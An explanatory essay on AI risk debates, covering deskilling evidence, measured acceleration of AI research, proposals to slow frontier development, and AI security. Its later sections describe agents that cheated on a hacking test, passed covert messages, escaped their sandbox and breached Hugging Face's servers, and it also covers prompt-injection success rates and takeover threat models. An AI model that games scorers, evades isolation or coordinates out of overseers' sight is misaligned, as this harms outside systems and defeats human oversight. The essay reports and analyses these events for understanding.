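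A Norwegian trial has since tested the question with a different design. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm, whether or not it was an adenoma.

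The six experienced doctors found such a growth in 28.3% of procedures before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after they stopped. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. That would be reassuring for a planned return to working without AI, but less so for a sudden outage, when doctors would be in the same position as those in Poland.

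There are other possible explanations. The Norwegian trial used a less well-tested measure, and three of the less experienced doctors did no more than 25 procedures each in the last phase. Its results are also compatible with a moderate loss of skill among experienced doctors, since the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a growth to 12% higher. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection didn't decline after doctors began using AI, though the doctors may have been improving anyway. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved doctors' later performance, but they studied only six doctors.

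These findings are far from being evidence about a catastrophe. If AI did cause the Polish result, doctors working without it would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. Such losses would lead to a breakdown of essential systems only if they occurred across many professions and lasted for years, the AI then failed almost everywhere at once, and people didn't relearn the work in time. The Norwegian trial looked for lasting losses and found no clear sign of them, and the colonoscopy studies didn't examine the other conditions.

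Lost skills are also weaker evidence for gradual disempowerment than they might seem, because people could stay excellent at their jobs and still lose their influence if employers no longer needed them. Chess players, for example, have kept improving since computers overtook them, but nobody needs a grandmaster to find the best move. The colonoscopy studies are more relevant to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, in which survival depends on how well people cope after a shock.

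*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how AI can disempower individual users, for example by distorting their view of reality or leading them to make value judgements that aren't really their own. It doesn't count reliance on AI by itself as disempowerment. The paper suggests that individual cases could add up if people working with AI produced work further from human values but still outcompeted people working alone. It also describes the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent, structural and pervasive than the disempowerment of individual users.

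### Control on paper and in practice

Even if AI did all the work, people would still own the companies, elect governments and go to court. Shareholders would receive the profits and could replace an AI that ran a firm badly. Voters could tax those profits, and anyone worried about losing control could ask an AI adviser what to do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author calls very rough, argues that the convincing accounts of people losing control either rely on misaligned AI, which doesn't do what its developers intend, or end with power concentrated among some people. Both outcomes could be terrible, but the remedies would be better control of AI systems and protection against human power grabs, rather than a general effort to keep people necessary.

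Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue while becoming less meaningful. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Formal power can outlast real power, as it has in the British monarchy. The tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but he can't decide how to spend it. However, the monarchy seems to have lost that power more through open struggle than gradual decline, since opponents executed Charles I in 1649 and drove out James II in 1688.

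Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital doesn't guarantee power during rapid technological change. His example is the English landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs in the industrial revolution. This supports slower change, which would give owners longer to move their money. But the landowners lost power to other people, so the example fits a shift of power among humans better than a loss by humanity as a whole. A better reason not to rely on capital is that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while someone who lives on dividends or state payments depends entirely on the government to protect or pay that income.

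Companies also have reasons to correct harm, because customers leave, investors sell their shares and courts award damages. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. These pressures work best when people can see the harm and trace it to a product. They might do little about a general loss of workers' influence, because each firm that replaced its staff with AI could still be serving its customers well.

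Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He argues that they include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would slow them down, such as protest, strikes and political conflict. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. His objection slightly overstates the case against Kasirzadeh, who mentions balancing feedback in a note but doesn't develop it. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI and protect workers so differently.

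The machine-breakers didn't stop mechanisation, so resistance may change how disempowerment happens without preventing it. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest. That argument is more convincing once machines have replaced most police and soldiers. Until then, employers and armies still need people, so strikes and refusals to obey can succeed. Fast layoffs might provoke them early, whereas slow ones might never seem worth fighting in any given year. Speed could therefore make disempowerment easier to resist, though Jedlička warns that the conflict itself could be among the most serious disruptions AI brings.

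Neither paper specifies how much loss of influence or resilience would be too much. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds "beyond which human influence becomes critically compromised" as a subject for research, and Kasirzadeh leaves evaluating them to other work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework and a clear definition, even for military systems alone. Without a threshold, it is hard to say what evidence would count against either theory or whether a given slowdown would be enough, and there is little basis for numerical estimates. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch's estimate of a 50% chance of extinction through a gradual handover to AI, but this is his personal judgement.

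A related objection is that Kasirzadeh's model is too complex to predict anything. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because the real world is complex too. This defends the hypothesis as a description but doesn't make it testable. She recommends developing it further with computer simulations, which could at least show which assumptions lead to collapse.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring labour's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and AI's role in writing laws, among other things. They report that labour's share of US GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Nine in ten of the executives that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect of AI on employment. A large, lasting fall in labour's share as firms adopted AI would support the economic part of the argument, but it wouldn't show that the change was permanent, because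 voters might still be able to reverse it.

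## Using AI to build AI, and proposals to slow it

AI laboratories are handing their work over to AI much faster than hospitals and ministries, which may take decades, and the laboratories' work includes building the next model. If a new model speeds up research, its successor arrives sooner and speeds up research further. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Some use the term for any AI that helps its developers, while others use it only for AI that builds its successor with no human involvement.

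The main danger is that there is less time to check each model. Suppose a laboratory produces a new model every six months and needs three months to check each one. If the pace doubles, the check ends just as the next model is ready. If it doubles again, two newer models exist by the time the check ends. Because each model helps write the code and training data for its successor, an unnoticed fault could pass from one to the next. AI could speed up the checks too, but people would then be relying on AI to check AI.

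### When the feedback sustains itself

Discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, so progress may not keep getting faster even with help from AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out which effect is stronger. Their model concerns algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. By one measure, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

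The result depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1%. The total effect of better algorithms on further discoveries is

total elasticity = direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research)

The direct effect covers everything except help from AI, including the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In industries from farming to semiconductors, it has been well below 1. If the total is above 1, progress speeds up even when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration.

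For example, suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability produces 0.8% more discoveries. The total is then 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.8. If AI becomes twice as useful in research, so that the same gain in capability produces 1.6% more discoveries, the total rises to 1.2. The table shows how long each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would then take if the first took a year.

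| Doubling | Total of 0.8 | Total of 1 | Total of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Third | 15.8 months | 12 months | 9.1 months |
| Fourth | 18.2 months | 12 months | 7.9 months |
| Fifth | 20.9 months | 12 months | 6.9 months |

If the total stayed at 1.2, the doublings would shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years, which is impossible. Long before then, research would run short of something AI can't supply fast enough, such as computing power for experiments, good data or human judgement, and the elasticity would fall.

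Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the feedback to sustain itself, by their calibration, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, but the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. A model ten points better would make research about 2.4 times as productive at 9% per point, compared with about four times at 15%. The 9% is a rough calculation from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true value has been rising.

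They also warn that AI might improve quickly at AI research without improving as much at other work. That would limit the economic effects but might not limit the danger much, because cyberattacks, for example, require many of the same programming skills as AI research.

A laboratory could also run out of time for checking even if acceleration is not self-sustaining. Companies keep buying more computing power, so progress can speed up even if the total elasticity is below 1. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before AI research was fully automated.

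### Measuring the speed-up

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August 2026. This measures Claude's share of the work, not the speed of research, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention.

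METR's investigation of Anthropic that autumn measured speed more directly. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's overall estimate was less precise, and it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

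METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered this number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the estimate is right, Anthropic would have progressed only about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI. The finding doesn't show that the acceleration was self-sustaining, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing.

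Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may explain part of the speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and credited these models. METR also thinks causes other than AI-assisted research played a large role in late 2025. A new training method could raise the pace for a while and then run out of easy gains, whereas a strong feedback loop would keep raising it. A year of data is too little to distinguish the two.

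The index has weaknesses too. It uses tasks that are easy to check, and AI may improve faster on these than on messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. And the estimate relies on models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic's published estimates had stayed below a doubling, at 1.5 or more in the documentation for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes models Anthropic hasn't released.

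Staff reports suggest a much larger effect. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Employees had put little effort into them, and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait days for an experiment to finish.

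In a July calculation, METR (2026) showed how a large increase in code can mean a much smaller gain in research:

gain for each researcher = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers spent half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, their overall gain is a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code. Even these estimates may be too high, because AI may use more lines of code to do the same job.

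The technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR's findings came later and concern another company, so he and METR could both be right.

METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress over the next year, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and it has little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he added that METR doesn't think AI can yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The best available evidence is therefore that AI has considerably sped up research at one leading company, but people still direct that research.

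### The case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used to think that slowing AI made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that when people proposed slowing down in 2023, he asked what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so he compared studying their dangers to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He now believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety research.

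Amodei changed his mind because AI research has accelerated since the summer and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, breaking into systems that had nothing to do with their task. He worries that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would equal the financial damage of several Hurricane Katrinas, and a long attack could also disrupt payments, hospitals and power.

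A slowdown would gain much less if AI sped up safety research as much as it speeds up development. But people still have to do some of the necessary work. According to NDTV Profit, Amodei's proposed uses for the extra time include fixing weaknesses in monitoring and training environments, studying what happens inside models, and improving testing. He also wants time for public debate, which AI can't do on people's behalf.

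Amodei links his phrase about pacing to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from industry employees. They may have seen models that outsiders haven't, which gives their concern some weight, but outsiders can't check what they have seen.

Paul Christiano makes a more pessimistic case in his 2026 Hinton Lectures, which he and Wiblin published in writing. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, and later led safety work at the US government's AI agency. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he spoke only for himself.

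He thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and people would be as unable to stop them as one person would be to stop the US military. He thinks the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go as fast as possible. He still considers the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies, but gives no number for it.

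Christiano says these are personal judgements. He says that no model or set of similar past events can supply the probability, and that other people might put it at 10% or 90%. His coin-flip estimate is therefore not a forecast. It also doesn't measure how much speed adds to the risk, because he gives no figure for slow, careful development.

Christiano argues that developers reward models for high scores, and that models increasingly cheat or lie to get them. Penalizing a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. He thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The attack is good evidence that agents can coordinate against their operators' wishes, but those exceptions make it much weaker evidence that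 they would try to overpower humanity.

Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now and build the security and institutions they would need to slow down more later. This argument is still fairly strong even if his probabilities are too high, because companies and governments that have never slowed AI development together may find it hard to do so for the first time in an emergency.

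### Evaluators, checkpoints and a waiting period

In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps. First, AI companies would accept embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with the same access as employees. They could check whether a company follows the safety practices it claims to. Some countries supervise banks this way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

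He also favours checkpoints. Once a model reached a given level of capability, its developers would have to show that it had particular safety properties before they could advance it further or deploy it. The length of the delay would depend on the evidence, so a company that quickly proved its model safe would lose little time. But the proof would have to come from tests, and capable models may recognise when they are being tested and behave well only then.

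On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with five principles for US legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the main proposals:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- embedded evaluators at AI companies
- a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to build its successors
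- safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further

Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period and said it might make the wait longer, according to The Straits Times's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

A waiting period before researchers could use a new model would delay its successor by less than the length of the wait, because they could keep working with the old model in the meantime. Suppose the successor needs 180 more days of research with the old model's help. The table shows how soon it would be ready if the new model could cut that work to 90 days or to 18.

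| Waiting period | New model needs 90 days | New model needs 18 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

In this example, Anthropic's 14 days would hardly matter when the new model is only twice as fast, but 60 days would make the shortest cycle four times as long. The rule slows development most when the feedback is strongest, which is when people most need the time. It doesn't limit speed permanently, however, because each model that finishes its wait is better than the last, and eventually the old model might be able to build the next one within 60 days.

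Anthropic's rule exempts safety research, which may be hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. Christiano and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI safer, but it also made chatbots far more useful. Amodei acknowledged in September that limits on using AI to improve AI may be easier to evade than checkpoints based on a model's behaviour. A waiting period would therefore depend heavily on the embedded evaluators.

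OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, responded within hours to the second essay. They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such limits would restrict how capable AI becomes instead of how fast it is developed.

Most of these measures would slow the arrival of new capabilities, but firms could keep adopting existing models and the number of agents could keep growing. A slowdown at the laboratories would give defenders longer to prepare for the next model. It would do little to reduce the reliance of thousands of organisations on the same few models, though they might have more time to learn how each model fails before replacing it. Anthropic has also limited deployment directly by pausing the general release of new frontier models until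 it gets better at detecting misuse.

### Whether a delay builds up an overhang

One objection to a pause is that chip production and research would continue, so a sudden jump in capability might follow. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every six months. Without a pause, developers might train a model with twice today's computing power after six months and another with four times today's after a year. After a year's pause, they could go straight to the larger model. AI would reach that level on the same date, but nobody could have learned from the model in between.

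Anthropic's delay shows how this could happen on a small scale. UA.News reports that the company is continuing smaller research projects and expects them to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. New algorithms from those projects could be ready to use as soon as training resumes.

The overhang would be a strong argument against a pause that ended all at once and achieved nothing in the meantime. It is weaker against checkpoints, because a regulator could require developers to release the stored capability in steps. Developers can also improve safety and security during a delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, began moving more than 100 other employees, and dealt with over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Some of those problems may have been trivial, but the next model will at least start in a more secure company.

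If AI companies expected a long slowdown, they might also order fewer chips, so less unused computing power would build up. A short pause wouldn't have this effect, because companies would still want the chips when it ended.

### Rivals and governments

The worry that a careful company will lose its lead by slowing down alone also applies to countries. Amodei estimates that the leading US laboratories are usually within months of each other and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to his plan. A six-week delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of the leading American company's lead over China, and the extra year or two that Amodei wants would use up all of it.

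He tries to resolve this by extending the lead as well as using it. He supports tighter controls on advanced chips, stronger protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. Distillation also partly answers the objection, because rivals who copy the leader will slow down somewhat if the leader does. But these measures treat China as an adversary, while the third step of the plan requires its cooperation.

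Amodei proposes starting with the international agreements that are easier to reach. Countries would first ban extreme uses such as AI-designed biological weapons, then require safety assessments before release. Limits on AI self-improvement and on the overall pace would come later. China could have good reasons to accept the first two, since a pandemic or an uncontrolled swarm of agents could harm it as much as anyone. A limit on pace is much harder to agree on, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage.

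Neither government has accepted such a limit. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). His administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments could use the talks to discuss limits, but the incident channel does not commit either of them to slowing down.

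Other companies have been more receptive in public. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies use, disagreed with it. Freedom Bunker counted four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. These releases show that a company gives up little by endorsing a slowdown that has no agreed terms. They don't prove that Google acted against its endorsement, because it may have trained the models before September.

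### Promises that outsiders can't check

Embedded evaluators are supposed to make such promises believable. METR's autumn investigation shows that access can be useful and that a company can limit it. METR saw internal data, interviewed about 15 key staff, and concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders could not have discovered this from published models alone.

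But Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's report. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The risk of helping other developers is a problem for any slowdown, because evidence detailed enough to verify progress in AI research may also help rivals speed up. A government agency could examine the evidence in secret, but the public would then have to trust the agency.

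The embedded evaluators, by contrast, could publish their findings independently, subject to limited restrictions on confidential and security-related material. How much they can publish will depend heavily on how narrowly companies interpret those restrictions. Amodei concedes that voluntary promises are not enough and says only a law can ensure that every company complies.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that a law would make the regulator a single point of failure. He argues that Amodei wants officials to be able to block dangerous models but doesn't explain who would keep those officials honest. Licensing several independent testers, as proposed, would reduce the problem a little but not remove it, because the government would still decide who gets a licence.

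### Who would profit from a slowdown

Le Pogam also thinks that established companies would write the rules to suit themselves, since they can afford the lawyers and new competitors can't. The November essay's timing encourages such suspicions, because it appeared 11 days after Anthropic went public in a share sale that raised $81.3 billion. A law that slowed every competitor could protect the company's position, and talk of dangerously powerful AI also advertises its products.

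The commercial incentives don't all point in that direction. Investors who have just paid for rapid growth may dislike a delay, and Anthropic's shares had briefly fallen below their initial price the week before. They were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November, the day of the essay, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of why they rose. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will extend its delay in January if safety work falls behind. Whether it does so even while competitors release stronger models would be a better test of his motives.

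Motives also don't determine whether the plan is right. Some critics think it is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei replies that stopping development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes people can build it safely. Casar's position makes more sense to someone who doubts that people can build it safely, since extra time would then not be enough.

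### The cost of waiting

A slowdown could also delay cures and economic growth, a concern Amodei takes seriously. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Existing models could still help with medical research during a slowdown, but patients who needed a discovery from a later model might die before it is made.

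About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about eight billion. Even if advanced AI ended all death on the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would allow about 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Counting only lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points.

Real AI would save far fewer people in its first year, which lowers the threshold, and counting future generations would lower it further. But many catastrophes would leave survivors, which raises the threshold, and a delay might not reduce the risk at all if it let a more reckless developer take the lead. Christiano's estimates of the risk are well above 0.75 points, so a reduction of that size is possible. On this calculation, someone who puts the whole risk at half a percent would have no reason to wait a year.

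## How security flaws relate to the larger risk

With more time, companies could fix more of the flaws in their AI systems before the next models come out. People disagree about how much those fixes would lower the chance of a catastrophe. Some expect a catastrophe to begin with the kind of flaw that security teams fix every week. Others think the flaws are symptoms of a problem that such fixes don't solve, or that the flaws have little to do with catastrophe.

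### What AI security covers

The best-known problem in AI security is prompt injection. An AI agent reads web pages, emails and documents while it works. If an attacker hides an instruction in that material, the agent may follow it as if it came from the user. The US standards agency, NIST, also calls this agent hijacking. Most software can keep commands separate from data, but a language model processes both as one stream of text, so there is no simple way to make it ignore every instruction that appears in the data.

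Three other problems determine how much damage a hijacked or misbehaving agent can do. An agent has excessive permissions if it can do more than its task requires, such as make payments when it only needs to read a calendar. Isolation is weak if an agent can get out of its sandbox, the restricted environment where developers run it. And anyone who steals a model's weights can run it beyond the developer's control.

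These problems make each other worse. A successful prompt injection does little harm if the agent can only summarise text. If the agent can also spend money, its owner may lose some, and if it can reach other computers, people who never used it may lose money too.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

The best-defended agents have become much harder to hijack. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8.

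OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of attacks made directly through chat, but an average of 3.77% of attacks hidden in material that agents read (TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026)). The two companies used different tests, so their results don't show whose model is safer.

Even with a score of zero, an agent's true failure rate could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence, if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what agents face. Real attackers also adapt when an attack fails. Andy Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, warns that tests with a fixed list of attacks give a false sense of security. In an earlier public competition that he describes, attackers defeated all 50 agents they tried, and 15% to 50% of the successful attacks also worked on other models.

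Attackers are more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figures would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The gap suggests that the model resisted reliably in some situations and was much weaker in others.

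The setting also strongly affects whether attacks succeed. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time even with safeguards on.

Safeguards outside the model can help as much as a better model. Anthropic found that improved safeguards in its browser extension cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. But OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and at scale even a low success rate means many successful attacks. If a million agents read the same hidden instruction and 0.05% of them obeyed it, the attacker would control 500 agents. That would probably lead to a lot of fraud, but it would be catastrophic only if those agents controlled something essential.

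### Four accounts of why the flaws matter

Paul Christiano's lectures contain the clearest version of the view that a catastrophe would happen through security flaws. An AI system trying to seize control would need computers, money and access, and it could get all of them by breaking into other people's systems. Christiano and Wiblin warn that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. The best argument for this view is that a secure system keeps out intruders whatever they want, so security work is useful even to people who disagree about AI's goals. But Christiano thinks AI would have other advantages besides hacking, including persuasion, robots and new weapons, and software repairs would do little about those.

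Ajeya Cotra of METR sees the flaws as early signs of a deeper problem. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she called the July attack on Hugging Face "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one people get. On this view, the agent's attempt to get out of its sandbox matters more than the weakness that let it out. Developers can fix that weakness quickly, but a stronger model trained in the same way may look for another and be better at finding it.

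A third view is that these are ordinary engineering faults and that extrapolating from them is misleading. An essay in the Breakthrough Journal, a magazine about technology and the environment, compares AI evaluations to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes so that engineers can see what breaks. A wing that breaks in such a test doesn't mean that airliners are about to crash. The essay's two writers admit that they have no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic claims. They argue that anyone predicting a catastrophe should have to show each step that would lead to it.

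The last account starts from the reasonable premise that experts and politicians can't work on everything at once, and it has two opposite versions. According to the Breakthrough Journal essay, fear of misaligned AI has taken time and attention away from the more obvious danger that people will misuse it. Paulo Carvao (2025) thought long-term risk and public accountability were giving way to innovation and speed in US policy.

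Some of these views are compatible, because a single weakness could be both an engineering fault and a possible cause of disaster. They differ on what a company should do after fixing the flaw. It can carry on if the flaw was the whole problem, but if the flaw was a symptom of a deeper problem, the company has to change how it trains its models, and perhaps how fast it releases them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

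OpenAI's agents showed several warning signs before July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents in training runs discovered in May that they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. They also found a way to reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to a hacking test called ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

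In early July, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found a new route to the internet and a new way to leave messages.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them used the message board and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

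Most of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had an impossible task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many agents had already worked out the answers by a forbidden method, but they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had done it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool the scorer. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not help them.

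The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its own agents might be responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His description fits a failed attempt to cheat on a test much better than an attempt to cause harm. The intrusion also shows that an agent can do serious damage without a harmful aim.

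Outsiders know an unusual amount about this attack, but not everything. OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The three investigators spent six days on site and had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Because that model had taken part in the attack, they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also noticed ordinary mistakes in its work.

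Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model also breached three organisations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, and says every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. These companies train their models in similar ways and test them for the same skills, which could explain the pattern.

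### Flaws, haste, scale and learned behaviour

No single cause was enough to produce the attack. The table sorts the main ones by what would have removed them.

| Cause | Kind | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown weaknesses in the package service and at Hugging Face | Flaw | Repair them |
| One set of credentials shared by many test agents | Flaw | Give each agent its own limited access |
| Monitors that didn't cover these tests | Flaw in procedure | Extend the monitoring |
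| Tests restarted before response leaders understood the message board | Possible haste | Investigate for longer |
| Tens of thousands of agents at once, some running for days | Scale | Run fewer agents, for less time |
| Cheating that training had rewarded | Learned behaviour | Change the training |
| Agents adopting other agents' goals | Learned behaviour | Change the training |

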